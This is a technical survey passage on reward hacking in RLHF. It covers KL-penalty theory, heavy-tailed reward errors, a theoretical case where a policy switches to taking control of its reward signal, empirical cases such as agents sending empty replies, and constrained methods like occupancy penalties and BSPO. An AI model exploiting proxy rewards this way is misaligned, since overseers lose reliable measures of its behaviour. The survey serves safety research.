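| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The less varied responses lie closer to the reward models' training data, at an average distance of 0.163 with the highest β and 0.175 with the lowest. But the reward models' scores for them differ more, and online RL exploits these differences sooner.

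The evidence for this chain is weak. Entropy was nearly the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82, although the paper's proof implies that a higher β should raise it. Disagreement grew mostly between the first two values of β, but the cumulative gap grew mostly between the last two. Three values would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs. β also affected the strength of the online penalty, so the experiment didn't vary the offline stage alone.

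The hacking measure has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means the proxy reward had risen less than accuracy, relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. This could happen if the first measured accuracy was zero. The formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about 10⁻⁷, and an accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size. The cumulative measure ignores negative gaps, so such an error would make the least conservative policy look safer than it was.

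The researchers did not measure closeness to the data well either. They computed the cosine distance between a reward model's internal representation of each response and the average representation of a sample of UltraFeedback examples. A response can be near the average of a varied dataset without being similar to any example in it. The responses also answered grade-school math problems, whereas UltraFeedback contains general instructions. A better test would measure the distance to the nearest training examples and check whether the reward models' errors, not only their disagreements, grow with that distance.

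## RL with a KL penalty when reward errors are extreme or the base model is only a predictor

Unlike DPO, online RL applies the KL penalty to responses that the current policy generates. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls the penalty the most popular way to restrain a language model during training on human feedback, and writes that most implementations use it as of 2026. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

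Two papers from 2024 argue that the penalty can fail even when the KL divergence stays small. This can happen if the reward model's errors are sometimes extreme, or if the reference policy merely predicts what trusted people would do.

### The best policy under the penalty

Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

To find it, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

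where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. After substituting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

Since exp(r/β) is always positive, π* has the same support as the reference policy, meaning that it can produce exactly the same responses. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

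The KL penalty may still allow very large changes in the probabilities of responses that the reference policy can already produce. Suppose the proxy gives a flawed response a reward of 1 and every other response 0.5, and the reference policy produces the flawed one 0.1% of the time. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces it 1.2% of the time. Halving β to 0.1 raises this to 13%, and halving it again to 0.05 raises it to 96%.

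### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive. The reference policy gives a blunt answer 80% of the time, which has a 25% chance of being inoffensive, and a polite answer 20% of the time, which is certain to be inoffensive. The best policy then gives each answer half the time, which is how often each would occur among the reference policy's inoffensive answers.

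On this view, RL with a KL penalty approximates a target distribution that is too complex to compute directly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target and failing to reach it. An error in the reward model makes the target bad, so a better training algorithm only reproduces the error more faithfully.

In the Bayesian reading, a one-point difference in reward with β = 0.1 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1, however uncertain the reward estimate is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) extends the formula to uncertain rewards. Averaging the evidence over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of β ln E[exp(r/β)], while guarding against unfavorable rewards gives −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]. If the uncertainty is normal with standard deviation s, the first formula adds s²/(2β) to the average estimate and the second subtracts it. For s = 0.3 and β =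 0.1, the adjustment is 0.45. Plain Bayesian averaging would therefore favor the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, and only the cautious formula discourages them.

Extra labels may not correct the errors that matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model with one good output and many bad ones that the proxy overrates. Suppose 1,000 bad outputs have a combined probability of 0.1% under the base model, and each expert label corrects the proxy on only one output. If the developer labels samples from the base model, even 1.8 million labels will leave about 165 bad outputs uncorrected on average, and a strongly enough optimized model will put most of its probability on those. About 20,000 labels are enough if the samples come from the paper's "envelope", which consists of outputs from the model optimized against the current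 proxy, with extra weight on the rarer ones.

Real reward models generalize from labels, so the true difference is probably smaller. But in Dandapanthula and colleagues' tests on clinical notes and a sycophancy task, reward hacking persisted when they corrected the proxy with labels on base-model samples and decreased when they used labels on envelope samples.

### A large reward for almost no KL divergence

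The penalty can fail more dramatically if very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X. A distribution has a heavy tail if P(X > t) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(ct) P(X > t) → ∞ for every c > 0

Power laws and log-normal distributions have heavy tails. Normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

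Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. The average reward is 2, and among responses above a threshold t it is 2t. Now let a new policy produce responses above t = 10,000 with probability 0.001 instead of 10⁻⁸, and scale down all other responses to make room. Those responses average 20,000, so the change adds about 20 to the average reward. Its KL divergence is

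0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

A higher threshold gives the same gain for even less.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Added reward | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 20 | 0.0105 nats | 101 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 nats | 101 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 0.000002 nats | 101 |

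Each tenfold increase in t lets the policy use these responses ten times less often. The KL divergence added per use depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows much more slowly than t, so the total KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average and can achieve any gain at any positive KL divergence.

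In the first row, the policy behaves as before in 99.9% of cases. If the extreme scores are errors and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward hardly changes while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward in their theorem only fails to improve. No value of β prevents it, because Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward and the penalized objective has no maximum.

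The construction also works for language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every distribution over texts has a token-by-token policy that produces it.

The KL needed to raise the average reward depends heavily on the reward's tail. Adding 20 to the average takes at least 17 nats with an exponential tail (average 1) and 200 nats with a normal distribution (standard deviation 1). Under the power law, best-of-n would need about 150 samples, or 4 nats, to add 20. It can't use the low-KL method because it never makes a response more than n times as likely, and the first row of the table requires a density ratio of 100,000. The coverage coefficient also reflects the change that KL misses, since it stays at 101 in every row.

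Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. Many other policies also achieve high penalized reward, and some might have high true reward too. The researchers consider a bad outcome more likely when the developer adjusts β to hold the KL divergence fixed. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme and its ordinary answers worse, without increasing the divergence.

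### Light tails and independent errors

The theory can give the opposite result when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the true reward V, the average of exp(X/β) is the same for every value of V. The best policy therefore has the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect reward model, as long as the averages of both factors are finite. For example, if V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2 in both cases. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is 4 nats instead of 2, because selecting for error adds 2 nats.

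A second set of theorems shows that heavy-tailed errors are also a problem when a threshold replaces the KL penalty. Here, the system returns a random response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising t eventually brings the true reward back to the reference policy's average. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the true reward again grows without bound as t rises.

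The independence assumption is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet responses scoring above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, while those scoring above 3 average only 0.34. Very few responses are good enough to score above 3 honestly, so most of them are mediocre ones with a lucky error. For still higher thresholds the average approaches 1 and never exceeds it. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, those near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.)

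This example shows that overoptimization can happen without heavy tails or an average bias. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Optimization may select features that raise the proxy's error and that people also dislike, but Kwa and colleagues leave open why this happens.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the goal and the error are independent. They prove that if the two are jointly normal, even if correlated, and the goal varies more, raising the proxy always raises the goal. In their other example, a power-law error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster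 when the error's tail is thinner. A developer therefore can't tell how much harm to expect by measuring how heavy the tail is.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail, but a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that generates random tokens.

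Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340, so a policy that produced it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at n of about 1.7 million, where the selected text would score about five standard deviations above average if rewards were normally distributed.

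These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart does not occur under a KL penalty with these reward models. They don't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in the true reward and the error could cancel, although that would be unusual. Kwa and colleagues expect that other reward sources could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

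A language model with a limited output length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum and is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is a useful approximation only if the largest rewards are enormous compared with typical ones. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats from the base model can raise the average reward by at most 0.07.

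Developers can therefore avoid the problem by capping the reward of each response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lower caps reduced reward hacking in PPO, much as a tenfold increase in the KL coefficient did. But a cap can make the reward less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid very large losses if its reward had a lower limit. Capping the average reward instead of each response's reward would make matters worse, because the policy could reach the cap with a few extreme errors and then return to the reference policy during the rest of training.

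*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to 1. Its method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. The method's good results on math and preference tasks are therefore little evidence for or against Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

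### Training with artificially heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heavy-tailed rewards in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they stretched a small reward model's scores by raising them to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of responses stays the same, so best-of-n would choose the same response.

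They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these rewards and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty and stretched rewards, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, which punish large density ratios more heavily than KL does, the gold reward typically rose and leveled off.

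This fits the theory, since only the size of the scores had changed. The comparison between penalties is less clear. Zhang and colleagues used the same β for both, and Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs had a stricter penalty. Some of the benefit may have come from that strictness rather than from the kind of penalty.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues passed the policy's token numbers, without the prompt, directly to a reward model that uses a different vocabulary. An earlier study had shown that this setup lets a policy find nonsense with abnormally high scores. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail during training, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. With Rényi penalties, the tail was thinner and the separate score leveled off. But the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy,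 and this heavy tail appeared only after optimization. The experiment is also poor evidence of how often extreme errors arise in ordinary training, where the reward model normally reads text in its own vocabulary.

If the KL penalty's purpose is to limit the harm from responses the reward model overrates, it should be unnecessary when the reward model doesn't overrate any. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with an ordinary reward model, PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model trained to give cautious scores, PPO did better without the penalty. The policy still ended up far from its starting point, so distance alone didn't cause harm here.

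### A reference policy that only predicts

Even a tight limit on KL divergence only keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, which is an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to such an imitation without being close to the people themselves.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence can be infinite between A and C even when A is close to B and B is close to C. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain file, and a model of this person gives the deletion a probability of 0.5%. The person's KL divergence from the model is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that deletes the file 5% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats from the model, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because the person never deletes the file.

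Ordinary training produces models that give some probability to things people never do. It penalizes this only slightly, but it heavily penalizes giving too little probability to what people did. A careful predictor should give these things some probability, because it can't be sure what a person would do in a new situation.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computer program that could describe the person's behavior. It favors short programs, halving a program's initial weight for each additional bit of length. Every program has a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both programs make the same predictions up to that event, so no data from before then can favor either one.

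The variant also needs little extra length, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search procedure, but not the plan that the search will find. If this takes 30 bits, the predictor gives the reward-maximizing plan a probability of at least about 2⁻³⁰ once the event occurs. Switching to the plan then adds at most 30 ln 2, or about 21 nats, in total to the policy's KL divergence from the predictor, however long the plan runs. By comparison, taking 1,000 independent actions that the predictor gives a probability of 1% each would add about 4,600 nats.

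Before the event, the policy can imitate the predictor and incur no KL penalty. More training data helps little, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL limit that would prevent the switch therefore also grows extremely slowly.

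The argument shows that some policy gets high reward with only a small KL penalty. It assumes that the optimizer can find that policy and that maximizing the reward is harmful, for example because the best way to get reward is to take control of the reward signal. No real system can compute the ideal predictor, and a language model only approximates it.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. It wrote the student's lines in a conversation and served as the reference policy for an RL agent that played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

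A constant KL penalty was hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

The agents learned to send empty replies. The student often sent nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added little to the KL divergence. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more exchanges into the conversation.

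GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more strongly optimized policy.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy adopt a behavior that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, though they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the training data. If they're right, the agent stayed near the base model but moved farther from the data that model learned from.

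Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. A per-token limit would therefore be misleading, because a long conversation could accumulate enough budget for a complete change of behavior.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a predictive model gives noticeable probability to simple behavior that people would rarely choose, and that RL can find and amplify it. But silence is simple whatever the reward, and no unprecedented event triggered it. The KL budget was also not very strict, since best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

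A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compares the result to adversarial examples, where small changes to an image fool a classifier. The commenter suggests checking for unusual behavior at several scales, because a teacher's silence can look ordinary token by token but odd in a summary of the conversation.

### Asking for help instead of guessing

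Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, based on an imitator from earlier work. This policy gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis about the trusted person that remains plausible. Here is an example with two equally plausible hypotheses.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply politely | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
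| Say nothing | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Change the subject | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | – | 10% |

The Bayesian average assigns silence a 5% probability, which RL can amplify. The cautious imitator assigns silence zero probability because one plausible hypothesis does, and it assigns the leftover probability to asking for help.

The imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, provided the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps. With a low enough cutoff for plausibility, the correct hypothesis stays in the set with high probability. A policy's KL divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a budget of 10 nats holds the policy within 10 nats of the person, and the policy still can't do anything the person would never do.

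The drawback is that people must be available to answer. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the sum of the cubed probability of asking over all time steps is finite. The probability must therefore approach zero, but may do so slowly. If it fell as t^(−0.34), for example, the system would still ask nearly 14,000 times in its first million steps.

The imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They consider a group of separately trained models a possible step toward one, but are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

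Another drawback is that the system becomes less capable. One objection in the LessWrong comments is that the plan works only until people want an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another comment is that where past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. One reply to this is that rewards generalize further than behavior, because people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it requires steps they wouldn't take themselves. If so, a limit based on imitation could block useful actions along with dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits what a system can achieve. They expect performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible.

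## RL held to the data by stricter constraints

A KL penalty compares a policy's actions with those of the starting policy, but does not account for the situations those actions lead to or the data the reward model was trained on. Two methods keep online RL and the same proxy reward but measure closeness differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, discourage tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data.

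### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually pick a proxy that works for the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary driving. Under RL, an autonomous car learns to stay stopped on the ramp. Highway traffic then moves quickly, while the cars behind it on the ramp wait forever.

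Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = E₀[(proxy − its average)/σ_proxy × (true reward − its average)/σ_true]

Here r is a correlation rather than a reward, E₀ is the average under the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The definition doesn't limit how much the two rewards differ on behavior the reference policy never produces. It covers both hand-written and learned proxies. For example, if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

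Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition is also narrower than the usual one because it excludes policies that exploit a flaw but still earn more true reward than the reference policy.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

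A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each combination of state s and action a, with later steps counting less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount γ is just below 1. A policy's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure, but a small change in the policy's actions can change that measure a lot.

Suppose an agent starts in a good state and may slip at any step into a bad state that it can't leave. The optimized policy slips twice as often as the reference policy.

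| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping per step | 1% → 2% | 0.01% → 0.02% |
| Share of time in the bad state | 50% → 66% | 50% → 67% |
| KL divergence between actions, averaged over time | 0.0013 nats | 0.000013 nats |
| KL divergence between state occupancies | 0.057 nats | 0.057 nats |

With the longer horizon, the same harm requires a hundredth as much KL divergence between actions. The agent incurs the penalty only until it enters the bad state, but if the proxy overrates that state, the agent receives the inflated reward at every later step.

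Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that, for any r below 1 and almost any penalty on action probabilities, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalized proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Similarly, in their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

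The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, because nothing happens between the prompt and the response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Let G be the optimized policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Let C be the coverage coefficient computed from occupancy measures. C − 1 is then the chi-squared divergence as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues include. If the policy visits no state and action that the reference policy never visits, its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

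(G − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))) / r

The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that bounds best-of-n's errors also limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder.

With r = 0.8 and C = 2, the subtracted term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. No policy at this distance can gain more than 1 in proxy reward, so the bound rules out a loss in true reward only when the proxy gain is at least 60% of the largest possible. With r = 0.3, the proxy gain must be at least 95% of the largest possible.

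The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that actually maximizes the bound can't do worse than the reference policy, but it may not do any better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy would improve both rewards but no policy raises the bound above zero. The designers also need to know r to set the penalty's strength, and r depends on the true reward, which they can't measure.

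### Results in five environments

Computing occupancy measures exactly is infeasible in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the optimized policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output, an estimate of the log density ratio, to calculate a penalty that they subtract from the proxy reward at each step.

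The experiments cover traffic, insulin dosing and three other environments. In insulin dosing, the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. In a gridworld, an agent standing in a sprinkler sees every tomato plant as watered. In the last environment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model is trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward.

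The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better. Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties on states alone and on state-action pairs, and the table shows the better of the two results.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | RL on true reward |
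|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

Every type of penalty prevented the collapse seen without one, but action penalties did essentially no better than the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin environments. Occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy in all four environments where they differ from action penalties. Their advantage over action penalties is clearest for insulin and tomatoes. In traffic it is smaller, at 140 with chi-squared and 80 with KL, but still larger than the standard deviation between runs. Penalizing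 states alone with chi-squared scored −2,180 in traffic, barely better than the reference policy.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. KL did better in the pandemic environment. In the tomato environment, the KL penalty on occupancy scored 7.07 in the main results, but the full results include 7.62 at another coefficient. The language-model scores are close, but one of the five KL runs failed badly, with GPT-4o-mini preferring its answers to the starting policy's only 12% of the time. It preferred the answers from each chi-squared run 52% to 54% of the time. Chi-squared was also easier to tune, since it beat the starting policy over a hundredfold range of coefficients, while KL did so over only a threefold range.

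In traffic, RL with the occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved 84% of the improvement over the reference policy that RL on the true reward achieved. The figure was 86% for insulin and only 16% for the pandemic. The shortfalls reflect both the achievable reward that the penalty gave up and what the proxy left out, and the pandemic proxy ignores political costs altogether. For tomatoes, the penalized policy outscored the policy trained on the true reward, so the latter was evidently not the best possible policy.

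The tuning was reasonably fair. In each of the four simulated environments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven chi-squared coefficients and 13 or 14 KL coefficients, using the same values for action and occupancy penalties. Occupancy penalties came in two versions, which gave them an extra chance to do well. But the researchers chose every coefficient by the true reward, which a real developer can't do, and a wrong choice could lower that reward substantially. In the insulin environment, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −47.5 thousand at its best coefficient, −164 thousand at one twenty times smaller and −113 thousand at one five times larger.

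The last of these results conflicts with the guarantee that a coefficient of σ_proxy√(1 − r²) or more keeps the policy from doing worse than the reference policy. The largest coefficient tested was σ_proxy, which is large enough for any r, but the median true reward was still far below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. A perfect optimizer could not have produced this result, so the estimated density ratios or the RL training must have been inaccurate. The best coefficient for traffic, insulin and tomatoes was a fifth of σ_proxy, which meets the guarantee's condition only if r is at least 0.98. The experiments show that the penalty is useful in practice, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

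These results also support only a broad version of the extrapolation account. Unpenalized policies mostly reached states and actions that the reference policy rarely visited and that had high proxy reward and low true reward. But four of the five proxies are hand-written formulas with no training data, so no fitted model was extrapolating. In those environments, the relationship between proxy and true reward held for ordinary behavior but not elsewhere, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart.

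### Optimizing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition of a proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. In the notation above, the policy's smallest possible gain in true reward is exactly

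rG − √(1 − r²) × √(C − 1 − G²)

With r = 0.8, C = 2 and G = 0.9, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the earlier bound. Both bounds reach zero at the same proxy gain, 0.6 in this example. The new bound therefore guarantees more improvement but does not show that any additional policies are better than the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original code trained the discriminator too little. In traffic, its loss stayed near 1.4, the loss of a network that can't tell the two policies apart at all. The resulting policy still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did. When they trained the discriminator for 200 passes per round, the loss fell below 0.2.

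They also reran the original method with the better discriminator. Its worst-case reward improved, and it spent much less time in behavior that the reference policy never showed. Some of the follow-up's benefit therefore comes from enforcing the original constraint properly. Longer training helped little on the insulin and pandemic tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator on the insulin task and found it accurate.

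The new policies had the best worst-case rewards, but this is a limited success because they were trained to maximize worst-case reward. Their true reward was only competitive with the older method's. In a broader test, Liu and colleagues scored fixed policies on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlation levels. The new policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less across a wide range of levels in both the traffic and pandemic environments.

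Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case reward, so they didn't need the true reward for tuning. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and that a developer who doesn't know r can't be sure which worst case is relevant.

Another version assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Designers can then look at the weights of the worst-case reward to see which features a policy could exploit. This version did best when its assumption held but did worse when the true reward used features that were missing during training.

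### Finding tokens that the data do not support

Closeness to the reference policy is only useful if the proxy is reliable there. Dai and colleagues instead model the reward model's own training data. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes how PPO estimates the value of unfinished text. PPO normally trains a network called the critic to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn. BSPO works as follows:

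1. Train the reward model to predict the next token of the responses in its training data as well as to score whole responses.
2. Generate responses with the current policy and score them.
3. Mark a token as unsupported if its predicted probability, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, is at most 0.0001.
4. Train the critic to give a value of −15, below any possible reward, to text that has just reached an unsupported token. For all other text, use the ordinary target.
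5. Update the policy with PPO, which makes tokens less likely if they lead to low values.

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages departures from the reference policy that the reward model could score accurately. BSPO directly changes the value target only for unsupported tokens. A supported token can still lose value if the policy is likely to generate an unsupported one after it. Once the policy generates only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary RL.

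Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows exactly which tokens have nonzero probability in the data, computes every value exactly and always picks the highest-valued token. In practice, BSPO uses a learned predictor, a threshold and PPO instead.

A more important limitation is that "best" refers to the proxy reward. Dai and colleagues explicitly assume a well-trained reward model. If the proxy overrates a supported response, the theorem implies that the ideal algorithm will exploit that error.

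Checking tokens one at a time also permits unusual responses. A long response passes even if each token has a probability of only 0.1%, although the response as a whole is then extremely unlikely. Repetitive text may also pass because repetition makes it predictable, as with the empty replies in Cohen and colleagues' conversations.

### Proxy and gold rewards under BSPO

The main experiments trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward and labeled the 30,000 comparisons used to train the proxies. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with these baselines:

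- PPO without a KL penalty.
- PPO with a KL penalty.
- Constrained PPO, which aims for a proxy reward just below the level at which gold reward had started to fall in earlier runs.
- Two ensembles of four reward models. One used the lowest of the four scores, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

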